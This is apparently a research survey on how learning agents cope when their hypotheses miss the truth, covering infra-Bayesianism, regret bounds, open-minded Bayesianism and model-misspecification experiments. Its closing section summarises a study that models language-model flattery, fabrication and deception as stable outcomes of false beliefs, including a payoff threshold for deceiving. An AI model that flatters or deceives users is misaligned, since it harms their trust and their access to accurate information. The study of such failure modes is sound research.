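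Demski was also dissatisfied with model-based agents. He wanted a single process that learned both beliefs and actions, and he complained that the main argument for AIXI's policy is that it is optimal according to AIXI's own beliefs.

In online discussions with Demski, Vanessa Kosoy instead judged an algorithm by what it achieves, without directly caring whether it contains a model. The usual test is a regret bound, which refers to utility, not prediction. The algorithms Kosoy uses to prove such bounds do sample hypotheses from a posterior, because this helps achieve low regret. Demski asked whether these bounds require the true environment to be among the hypotheses. Kosoy replied that they usually do, but that for partial hypotheses, which only constrain what may happen, this only requires the environment to have some regularity the agent can learn.

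Kosoy's test suits Demski's original question, which was about reaching a goal, and allows a direct comparison of Bayesian and model-free learners. But the usefulness of a regret bound depends on its assumptions, which Demski's analysis helps to identify. Thompson sampling needs a true hypothesis among those it considers, while the Q-learner needs suitable states and a policy that can recover from any history.

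### A Bayesian with beliefs only about rewards

An agent can be both Bayesian and model-free. Suppose the delivery robot's hypotheses concern only how many parcels each of the eight three-day policies delivers on average, and it treats these eight averages as unrelated. The robot is Bayesian because it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. It is also model-free, because it learns which policies deliver the most parcels without predicting anything about bridges or ships.

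When ships come every third day, the best policy delivers 2.5 parcels per cycle and the next best delivers 2. Fifty cycles of each policy, or 1,200 days in total, are enough to tell them apart reliably. The robot needs a reason to keep trying policies that look bad at first. It also still assumes that each policy has a stable average, which is false if the ships change their timetable.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use what they call a policy emulator, an object between a world model and a list of policy values. It is a small artificial environment in which every policy in the set earns nearly what it would earn in the real one. The learner builds the emulator, then chooses the policy that does best in it. This is a form of value equivalence that covers a whole set of policies. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show how to build an emulator efficiently when a few hidden states produce a huge variety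 of observations. The learner must be able to return to any state it has seen and start from a suitable range of states, but it doesn't need to learn to predict the observations.

With a twenty-day timetable, the robot that treats every policy separately has over a million averages to learn. Trying each policy for fifty cycles would take almost three million years. If the robot assumes that today's choice of route has no effect on any other day, it has only 40 averages to learn, one for each route on each day of the cycle. It can then try each route fifty times on each day in 100 cycles, or about five and a half years. But if the assumption is false, for example because the bridge turns away vehicles that crossed the day before, the robot may settle on the wrong timetable however long it learns. The designer of either kind of learner must therefore decide how much the results of one policy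 should count as evidence about another.

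## Can Bayesian learning be changed so that missing hypotheses do less harm?

A designer who can't describe the whole world can often state a few facts about it. An ordinary Bayesian agent can't use such a fact on its own, because each of its hypotheses must assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. Lowering the learning rate helped with linear regression, but it doesn't change this requirement. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, drops the requirement, so a hypothesis can describe only part of the world.

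### Hypotheses that leave things open

In Kosoy's simplest example, the agent knows only that two bits differ, so the pair must be 01 or 10. A Bayesian would have to pick a probability for 01, such as one half. Kosoy's hypothesis is instead the set of all distributions that give 01 a probability of p and 10 a probability of 1 − p, for any p from 0 to 1. This is a partial hypothesis, because it constrains what may happen without giving every event a probability.

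The value of a payoff under a partial hypothesis is its lower expectation, the smallest average payoff under any distribution in the set. A bet that pays 1 if the bits differ is worth 1. A bet that pays 1 if the first bit is 0 is worth 0, because p might be 0, and a bet that pays 1 if the first bit is 1 is also worth 0, because p might be 1. But these last two bets together are worth 1, since one of them must pay. Under a single probability distribution, the value of two bets together is always the sum of their separate values, so no single distribution could represent this ignorance.

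The agent then follows the maximin rule and chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. It can also consider many partial hypotheses at once. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains that the agent puts an ordinary prior over them. The value of a policy is then

w₁ × (its worst case under hypothesis 1) + w₂ × (its worst case under hypothesis 2) + …

where the w's are the prior probabilities. The agent averages between hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst within each one. If every set contains just one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

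Partial hypotheses can describe a simple pattern in a world that is otherwise too complex to model. For the box whose answers no program can compute, an agent can still hold the partial hypothesis that each written copy matches its answer, because this hypothesis doesn't specify what the answers are.

The delivery robot could also use a partial hypothesis. Suppose it plans three days at a time, and one of its partial hypotheses is that a parcel sent over the bridge would be late on at most one day in each three-day cycle. The hypothesis doesn't specify which day, and the day may change between cycles. Always taking the bridge then delivers at least 2 parcels on time per cycle, while always taking the road delivers 1.5 on average. "Bridge, bridge, road" also guarantees only 1.5, because the bad day might be one of the first two. The robot therefore always takes the bridge. The hypothesis is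 true when ships come every third day, although it contains nothing about ships.

### Keeping later choices in line with earlier plans

Maximin causes trouble when the agent learns something partway through a plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, as in Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If it isn't, the agent learns this, bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right.

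Before the draw, a plan to bet on black has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the proportion, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, so its chance of winning may be as low as 1/3. The agent plans to bet on black.

When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. The chance of black is then between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1. In the worst case, a bet on black is now worth 0 and a bet on red is worth 1/3, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red. Kosoy told AXRP that this inconsistency was why the theory was made more complicated than sets of distributions.

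Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule that removes it. Each member of the set now consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b, and it values a payoff f at

λ × (average of f under μ) + b

After an observation, the agent deletes the outcomes that can no longer happen and leaves the remaining probabilities as they were. It then adds to b whatever its plan would have earned in the deleted outcomes. If the urn has k black balls, a probability of 1/3 stays on red and k/90 stays on black. The constant becomes (60 − k)/90, the amount that the agent expected to win from yellow. The two bets are now worth

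black: k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 2/3

red: 1/3 + (60 − k)/90, which is 1/3 in the worst case

and the agent keeps to its plan. In general, it then rescales everything so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1, but in this case that changes nothing.

When every set contains one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four problems with two arms, and their program made the same choices as a Bayesian agent. With larger sets, the agent has to keep track of what it would have won in situations that didn't arise. Few agents can work out their whole policy in advance, but any that could would not need the rule.

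### What the agent can guarantee

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) turned the idea into a learning problem. In each round, the agent chooses an arm, and an adversary chooses the outcome's probability distribution from a set for that arm. The agent doesn't know these sets, but it has a class of hypotheses about them. Later work calls these problems robust bandits.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to tasks with several steps. Suppose M is a true partial hypothesis, which means that the actual distribution of outcomes always lies in the set M allows, whatever has happened before. Let V(M) be the highest reward per round that any action guarantees under M. The agent's regret over T rounds is

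T × V(M) − the agent's expected total reward

in the worst environment that M allows. If this regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis in the class, the agent will eventually earn about V(M) a round or more. If several hypotheses are true, it does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. The robot with the hypothesis about one late day per cycle will deliver about 2 parcels per cycle in the long run. If its class also includes the hypothesis that the bridge is late only on the third day, it will deliver about 2.5.

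Appel and Kosoy prove such bounds for several kinds of problem. For tasks that consist of separate episodes with a limited number of states and actions, the regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method. If regret is instead measured against the best policy in hindsight, which is the more common standard, no learner can avoid regret that is exponential in the length of an episode for some of these tasks.

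The guarantee still requires a true hypothesis, but this requirement is much easier to meet. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, so a class that contains it is never incomplete, but that hypothesis guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The designer therefore has to find true constraints that are strong enough to be useful. If two ships sometimes arrive in the same cycle, the robot's hypothesis is false and guarantees nothing. A weaker version, in which the bridge is late at most once with probability at least 0.99, would still guarantee 1.98 parcels.

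The guarantee does not protect the agent from traps, because a hypothesis has to hold after every possible history. In the world with two doors, an agent that has gone through the wrong one earns 0 whatever it does, so any hypothesis that guarantees more than 0 is false in that world.

Maximin makes it easier to handle opponents that predict the agent. In matching pennies, suppose the agent's only hypothesis allows any move by the opponent. Showing heads or showing tails is worth 0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin wins half the time if the opponent can't foresee the result. A maximin agent therefore has a reason to randomise, unlike the Bayesian with coin hypotheses.

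Other predictors reward the agent for being predictable. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Kosoy leaves the prediction open but assumes that infinite utility would follow a wrong prediction. An agent that plans for the worst case then ignores wrong predictions and takes only the closed box. Kosoy acknowledges that the method can fail if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

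Aryal and colleagues tested a version with payoffs of 10 and 1. Their agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the right threshold. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test did not involve learning.

### Which of these problems can a computer solve?

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may need an impractical amount of computation. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026), Kosoy and Pathak look for cases where a fast algorithm exists. In their main case, an arm is a point in a ball, an outcome is a point in another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis fixes certain linear combinations of the average outcome for each arm, and the adversary controls the rest. One such constraint is that the averages of the two bits add up to 1.

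Their first learner divides the T rounds into blocks and plays one arm throughout each block. It keeps a region, small at first, of the average outcomes it considers possible. For each block, it chooses the arm with the best worst case within this region. If the block's average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. If the average falls inside, the learner earned nearly as much as it expected, so it lost little in that block.

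A surprising block can be costly, but the number of such blocks grows only with the logarithm of their length. With blocks of n rounds, the total regret is roughly

n + T/√n

This is lowest when n is about T^(2/3), which makes the regret roughly T^(2/3) as well. The learner may never discover everything the adversary could do, but options the adversary never uses don't add to the learner's regret.

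A second learner ends a block as soon as the outcomes are surprising enough, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, the regret is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. Kosoy and Pathak credit GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with this improvement. No learner can do much better, because the problem includes a standard problem for which the lowest possible regret is known to be about √T.

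Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle, in two dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case quickly. The same happens if the arms form a shape with many flat faces, or if the constraints are slightly more complicated. In these cases, choosing the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where choosing the arm is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

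With only a few arms, the problem is tractable but less novel, because it reduces to one that Exp3 already solves. Exp3 is a relative of Hedge for learners that see only the result of the arm they played. Partial hypotheses therefore add the most when there are too many arms to try separately, but so far only a narrow class of those problems has a fast algorithm.

### The trap-bandit test

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones in an experiment with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent only has to learn which arm pays more often. In a risky world, that arm also sometimes loses 1,000.

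All the agents start with the same ordinary prior over which arm gives a reward more often. The Bayesians also assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and assumes the worse of the two worlds. Some of the Bayesians are greedy, meaning they always choose the arm with the highest expected reward, and the others use Thompson sampling. The table gives the results for mostly risky worlds, where the true chance of risk was 99%, and mostly safe ones, where it was 1%.

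| Worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampler | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| Mostly risky | Thompson sampler | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
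| Mostly safe | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Mostly safe | Thompson sampler | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets are consistent with a trap that loses 1,000 on 1% of pulls, and with runs of 100 rounds. Under those assumptions, the trapped arm averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the trapped arm once. The greedy Bayesian with the bad prior behaved like an agent that keeps pulling it until the first catastrophe, which would happen within 100 rounds in about 63% of runs.

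In safe worlds, the cautious agent loses 0.4 each time it avoids the better arm, so a median regret of 39.6 means it avoided that arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. The agent had learned which arm gave a reward more often, then avoided that arm in case it was a trap.

The problem in this experiment is a bad prior, not a missing hypothesis. The Bayesian agents' hypotheses included both the safe and the risky worlds, and a greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. Even an inaccurate prior that gave each world a probability of one half would have kept a greedy Bayesian out of the trap. Once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10q, where q is the probability of a risky world, and this is below 0.3 whenever q is above 4%.

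Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues is closer to the original problem. The success rates of two arms change every round in an unknown way, but the first always stays between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one particular pair of rates, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would choose the second arm.

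The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing the second arm even if the first has succeeded more often for a thousand rounds, because an adversary might be luring it. If the rates stay at 0.7 and 0.4, it loses an average of 0.3 per round forever. This is consistent with the regret guarantee, because the agent's only hypothesis guarantees no more than 0.4. To do better, the agent would need a more specific hypothesis, such as that the first arm always succeeds at least 60% of the time. Aryal and colleagues note that their agents' regret remains linear.

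### Adding hypotheses along the way

A designer can also leave the hypotheses precise and let the agent adopt new ones when somebody thinks of them. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn call this open-minded Bayesianism. In one of their versions, the agent reserves part of its prior for a "catch-all", which stands for every hypothesis that nobody has stated yet, and draws on this reserve to give each new hypothesis a prior. In another version, the agent gives the new hypothesis a posterior of its choice and reduces the posteriors of the others in proportion.

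Suppose the delivery robot is nearly certain of Clear when an engineer suggests the ships' timetable, and the robot gives the suggestion a probability of 0.1. Over the next three days on the bridge, the timetable gives the three results a probability of 1, while Clear gives them a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The odds on the timetable rise from 1:9 to about 1.4:1. By the next shipping day, the robot values the bridge at about 0.33, so it takes the road.

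This works well if the suggestions are good. An ordinary Bayesian with the true hypothesis in its class is certain to predict correctly in the long run. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, found that an open-minded Bayesian may lack this guarantee if bad suggestions keep coming, even after somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

A new hypothesis can mislead the agent if someone tailors it to data they have already seen. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent believes so. After 20 flips, someone proposes a hypothesis that assigns a probability of 1 to exactly those 20 results and 0.9 to heads on the next flip. The fair-coin hypothesis assigns the same results a probability of about one in a million. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior only a thousandth as large, the posterior odds now favor it by about a thousand to one, and the agent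 expects heads.

More flips will show that the new hypothesis is wrong, but by then someone can propose another. The catch-all limits the total prior for new hypotheses, so later ones must start with less. But the next proposer can make up for each halving of the prior by waiting for about one more flip, so the agent's forecasts never settle on one half. If the proposals eventually stop, this problem disappears, and the usual theorem applies from then on.

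Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by ignoring how well a new hypothesis fits the old data. In their simpler version, all future hypotheses share a fixed budget of posterior probability. If the first newcomer gets 1/4, the next 1/8, the next 1/16 and so on, the existing hypotheses shrink by a factor of

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/16) × … ≈ 0.58

in total, however many newcomers arrive. The true hypothesis therefore keeps a grain of truth in the agent's forecasts. The calculation doesn't depend on the hypothesis being true, so the bound on log loss also survives. From the moment a hypothesis joins, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most a constant. In this example, the later arrivals add less than one bit.

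The version they prefer keeps the catch-all and treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. They borrowed this method from research on combining forecasters. For both versions, they prove that the agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. They conjecture that the same holds for forecasts of the distant future.

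The drawback is that a good new theory gets no credit for explaining old evidence. If the robot has already seen ten full cycles, it has to disregard the fact that the timetable fits them about 80 billion times better than Clear does. This does little harm here, because three more days of evidence are enough. It would matter much more if new evidence were slow to arrive.

The theorem is also only about prediction. If the robot has settled on the road and a new hypothesis makes the same predictions about the road as the old ones, the robot's observations can't help it choose between them. Convergence on the truth still requires someone to eventually propose the true hypothesis, which is unlikely if that hypothesis is too complex for the agent to compute.

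Sterkenburg and de Heide assume that new hypotheses come from outside and leave open when the agent should accept one. Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes*, include the source of new hypotheses in their theory. Their agent has explicit theories and implicit beliefs about all possible hypotheses. The implicit beliefs exist only as a process that generates new theories, so the agent implicitly considers a theory likely if the process is likely to produce it. Sunehag and Hutter ask how an agent should act on a limited sample of theories and what an ideal process for generating them would be.

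### A market of forecasters

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that is right about the box's copies but wrong about its answers can end up with less probability than one that is mediocre about both. A market avoids this because traders can bet on what they know about and ignore the rest.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant developed with several colleagues, uses a simulated market to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim turns out true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. The traders are programs with limited running time. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a trader found a pattern that the prices didn't reflect, it could keep profiting from it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

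Kosoy proposed using such a market, with shares in future events, to forecast an agent's observations. The agent would maximise ordinary expected utility, using the market's prices as its probabilities. Suppose the observations come in pairs of bits that always differ, but the market gives only a 70% probability that the next pair will differ. A trader can buy shares in the next pair differing and gain 0.3 each time, until the price approaches 1, without ever betting on whether the first bit will be 0.

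The same approach works for any partial hypothesis. If the market's forecast lies outside the hypothesis's set of distributions, some bet would gain on average under every distribution in the set. A trader that makes these bets pushes the forecast towards the set. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds rely on a version of this idea, because the part of their algorithm that estimates the environment is modelled on a prediction market.

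Kosoy's motive was long-term planning. Learners such as Hedge do well without a true hypothesis, but they would need to see the results of many plans that take years before they could judge one. A forecaster that has learned a simple regularity can apply it to a plan that nobody has tried. Kosoy acknowledged that an agent using the market would still need to explore to learn about actions that it doesn't normally take.

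These guarantees hold only in the long run. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, the theory of logical induction gives neither an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can achieve nor a useful estimate of how much computation a particular task will need. An engineer therefore can't tell from the theory whether the prices will be any good within the agent's lifetime.

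### Hypotheses that have to deliver

The market is still a method of prediction, and a good forecast can lead to a bad action. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a theory in which hypotheses compete on reward. Each hypothesis specifies an action and the reward to expect from it. Roughly, the theory requires an agent to test each hypothesis infinitely often, provided it can compute the hypothesis efficiently, and to follow those that reliably deliver the high rewards they specify.

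For the delivery robot, one hypothesis might be "always take the bridge, and 90% of the parcels will arrive on time". This is false when ships come every third day, because only 67% then arrive on time. The hypothesis "take the bridge, the bridge and then the road, and 2.5 parcels out of three will arrive on time" is correct if the robot starts on the right day, and the robot can follow it without knowing why it works. In the disaster bet, H1 predicts a gain from betting, but betting leads to a loss, so an agent of this kind would reject H1's recommendation to bet, however well H1 predicts A and B.

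The requirement to keep testing also stops the agent from settling on the worse arm when the two arms succeed 60% and 90% of the time. The agent has to keep testing the hypothesis that the second arm succeeds 90% of the time, and the tests confirm it.

Oesterheld and colleagues designed the theory for agents that can't work out all the consequences of what they know. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent offered a bet on the trillionth digit of π already knows the digit. This assumption leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent, for example because other players are predicting it. Under the new theory, the agent can treat the digit as uncertain and judge advice about such bets by its results.

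In games, however, the requirement alone doesn't determine how well agents will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which is game theorists' name for a result showing that a repeated game can have many different outcomes. For example, two agents that both meet the requirement may or may not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

It also doesn't protect the agent from traps, because the agent can't test both doors when the wrong one is fatal. In safer environments, the problem is that the tests have no deadline. An agent that tests a hypothesis in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on will test it infinitely often, but only seven times in the first million rounds.

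## What have experiments shown, and which experiment would answer the question?

The experiments that Demski discussed with Lukasz Stafiniak in 2012 don't seem to have led to published results. Other researchers have run experiments that bear on his question, though few designed them to answer it. Some of the most relevant come from robotics, where engineers often have to plan with a simplified model because the real system is too complicated.

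### Choosing a model by what it earns

Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013), in *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, compared two ways of choosing a model from an incomplete class. Maximum likelihood picks the model that gives the recorded data the highest probability, while Reward Based Model Search picks the model whose resulting policy earns the most reward. The results bear on Bayesian agents too, because with plenty of data a Bayesian agent usually ends up with nearly the same model as maximum likelihood.

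This second method has to estimate how much reward a policy would get without trying it, so it assembles imaginary runs from recorded steps. At each point in a run, it computes the policy's action, finds the recorded step that began in the most similar state with the same or a similar action, and moves to the state where that step ended. The estimate is the average reward over ten such runs. The search starts from the maximum-likelihood model and from many random ones, adjusts one parameter at a time, and keeps a change if the estimated reward goes up.

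In the first test, a simulated car had to climb out of a valley to the top of the right-hand hill. It lost 1 point per step, up to 500. Maximum likelihood and selection by reward both used a standard formula for the car's motion with two adjustable numbers. The simulation also contained a rock that slowed the car, and a second valley to the left where the car behaved differently. With data from 2,500 episodes of random driving, the maximum-likelihood model never got the car to the top, even when the rock had no effect, because data from the left valley distorted the fit. With a small rock, the model chosen by reward scored about −123, as good as a planner that knew the true dynamics.

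Removing the left valley's data by hand helped maximum likelihood only a little. Without that data, it scored −182 with the small rock, but the car failed to reach the top when the rock's effect was twice as large.

In the second test, a cart had to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps, earning at most 1 point a step. The models had three adjustable parameters, the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length, but left out a wind that pushed the pole down. The table gives the average scores after 10,000 episodes of data.

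| Strength of the wind | Model chosen by likelihood | Model chosen by reward | Planner that knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 449 | 457 | 464 |
| 0.1 | 453 | 446 | 464 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 390 | 447 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 385 | 413 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 235 | 278 |

A light wind did not hurt the maximum-likelihood model's performance, but a slightly stronger one ruined it. More data didn't help. At a wind strength of 0.2, the model scored 171 after both 50 and 20,000 episodes.

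Joseph and colleagues distinguish the loss due to the model class from the loss due to how the learner chooses a model within it. At a wind strength of 0.3, some model in the class scored 385, so the class itself accounted for at most about 28 points of the loss. Choosing by likelihood accounted for at least another 342.

The third test used a real machine, a thin plate that had to stay upright in flowing water. The models were the same three-number equations, which contain nothing about water. The training data came from 45 minutes of operation by controllers that had never kept the plate upright for more than a few seconds. The plate stayed upright for the full ten seconds in all ten trials with the model chosen by reward, and for an average of 0.8 seconds with the maximum-likelihood model.

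These results are strong evidence that acting on the best-fitting hypothesis can lead to poor decisions in a realistic task. Poor exploration can't explain the difference, because both methods learned from the same recorded data. But the comparison didn't equalise computing power, and the reward method has to work out a new policy for every model it considers. The reward method also needs recorded steps close to those a good policy would take, and a designer has to decide which states count as similar. Its guarantee of finding the best model in the class assumes infinitely dense data and unlimited computation.

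### Accurate forecasts and poor control

A neural network can represent far more than three-number equations can, but the same problem can still arise. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied 1,000 networks trained to predict a cart and pole and 2,400 trained to predict a simulated running robot. They compared each network's accuracy at predicting the next step with the reward a planner earned using it.

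Networks that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward. This relationship weakened as the data used to measure accuracy covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend when it covered all of them. A planner needs good forecasts for the states it will pass through, and average accuracy over all states mostly measures forecasts for other states.

Lambert and colleagues also showed that a small change to a model can make it much less useful for planning. They took a network with which the planner earned 176 points and searched for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the model's likelihood. By altering only the last layer, about 1% of the network's parameters, they reduced the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. Two models with almost the same log loss can therefore differ greatly in value, as H1 and the truth did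 in the disaster bet. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the worse model, because the researchers deliberately searched for it.

They then tried giving more weight to data near the path an expert would take. This helped when there was little data, but it requires the designer to know the best path in advance.

*Mismatched No More* (2021) describes two ways planning can exploit a model's errors. An agent may seek out the few states where a generally accurate model is wrong, or it may avoid actions that would expose an inaccurate model's errors. The paper proposes training the model and the policy together. A classifier learns to tell real steps from the model's predictions, the model learns to make realistic predictions, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. An algorithm loosely based on this idea performed as well as earlier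 model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

Most model-based methods still aimed at accurate prediction in 2023, according to a survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A later thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), argues that the mismatch is often tolerable for an agent with a single task, because its model only has to be accurate for the situations it usually meets, but becomes critical when the environment changes. The thesis also warns that agents that explore by seeking out situations where their model predicts badly, a common method, may waste time on random or irrelevant events.

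*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent planning with an incomplete class of models can find a nearly optimal policy by repeatedly refitting its model with any method whose average regret goes to zero. The guarantee requires that some model in the class has low error on the training data and that the data cover a good range of situations. The two-armed example violates the first condition when the arms succeed 60% and 90% of the time, because no hypothesis in the class is right about both.

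The experiments with neural networks are weaker evidence about missing hypotheses than those of Joseph and colleagues, because a large network may be able to represent the true dynamics closely and still predict badly in states where it has seen too little data.

### Small Bayesian agents

None of the learners above kept a full posterior over its hypotheses. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built an agent that comes much closer to AIXI. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* describes it as the first approximation that a computer can feasibly run. The agent predicts with context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many models in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. They report encouraging results in several environments that were random, unfamiliar to the agent and only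 partly visible to it. A Bayesian agent with a broad but limited class of hypotheses can therefore work, but these results don't show how much it loses when the truth lies outside that class.

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested several relatives of AIXI in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile held a dispenser that gave an agent standing on it 100 points three quarters of the time. The agents could sense only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls. In the main version they knew the layout and had 100 hypotheses, one for each tile where the dispenser might be, so one of the hypotheses was true.

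The agents still had difficulty because they could plan only about six steps ahead. A Thompson sampler did worse than an agent that averaged over all the hypotheses, since it would pick a hypothesis that placed the dispenser far away and then be unable to plan a route there. The averaging agent did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one only three quarters of the time. With a reliable dispenser, one visit to an empty tile ruled that tile out, so the agent soon had few hypotheses left to guide its short plans.

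A second class of hypotheses treated every tile as a separate unknown. Aslanides and colleagues write that the averaging agent did significantly better with this class because it explored more. But *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), an earlier thesis on the same software, reports that the agent earned less with it because it kept exploring after finding the only dispenser, so the effect of the larger class is unclear. In the thesis, Thompson sampling also did much better than a Q-learner that explored at random, but one of the sampler's hypotheses was true.

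Short planning and poor exploration can thus look like the effects of a missing hypothesis. The trap-bandit test had a similar limitation, since its Bayesian agents also had the true hypothesis. An experiment on incomplete sets of hypotheses needs a control agent that is identical except that its set includes the true hypothesis.

### Epistemic Traps: the theory

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory of Berk-Nash equilibrium to language models. They argue that an agent with a false model of the world may judge flattery, made-up facts or deception to be its best choice, and that the results may then confirm that false model. On this account, such behaviour isn't just an error left over from training.

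Their model of flattery has the same structure as the example with two arms. A user says something false, and the agent can agree or correct the user. The user approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H, and the agent again assumes that these probabilities add up to 1.

An agent with a correct model would learn to be honest whenever p_H is higher than p_S. An agent with the false assumption can only settle on honesty when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. As in the earlier example, it may settle on either response if both rates are above one half, and it keeps switching if both are below. The same calculation applies to made-up facts if we replace agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a less polished truth.

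Xu and colleagues use Berk-Nash rationalizability, a later idea from Esponda and Pouzo, to find every behaviour that might persist. We start with all the actions and delete any that no best-fitting belief would make optimal, where the data may come from any mixture of the remaining actions. We repeat this until no more actions can be deleted. If the agent is a Bayesian whose beliefs settle on the best-fitting hypotheses, every action it keeps taking survives the deletion. But an action can survive even if the agent will eventually give it up.

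Their model of deception involves a choice between an honest action with a fixed payoff V_H and a deceptive one. Deception pays V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone catches the agent, where V_S is the highest of the three payoffs and V_F the lowest. The two actions are equally good when the probability of being caught is

p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

With payoffs of 100, 10 and −100, this threshold is 90/200 = 0.45. The agent's hypotheses are all the values within some interval that the probability of being caught could take. Xu and colleagues assume that the true probability is above the threshold, so honesty is the better policy. Under this assumption, they prove a theorem with three cases.

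If the whole interval lies below the threshold, the agent deceives forever. Suppose it can only believe that the probability of being caught is between 0 and 0.1, and the true probability is 0.9. Its best-fitting hypothesis is 0.1, so even after being caught thousands of times, it still expects deception to earn 80 a round, when it actually loses 80.

If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the agent is always honest, whatever the true risk. If the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not, but deception survives the deletion process. An honest agent gets no evidence about the risk of deception, so it might believe the risk is below the threshold and try deception.

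Xu and colleagues call this last case "brittle alignment" and conclude that deception can persist. That seems too pessimistic for a Bayesian with a full memory, because each attempt at deception gives it evidence about the risk. If it kept trying, its posterior would settle on a value above the threshold and it would stop. It can therefore deceive only a finite number of times if its prior covers the whole interval.

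### Epistemic Traps: the experiments

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. They relied on the language models to learn from a record of recent actions and results in the prompt, without any retraining.

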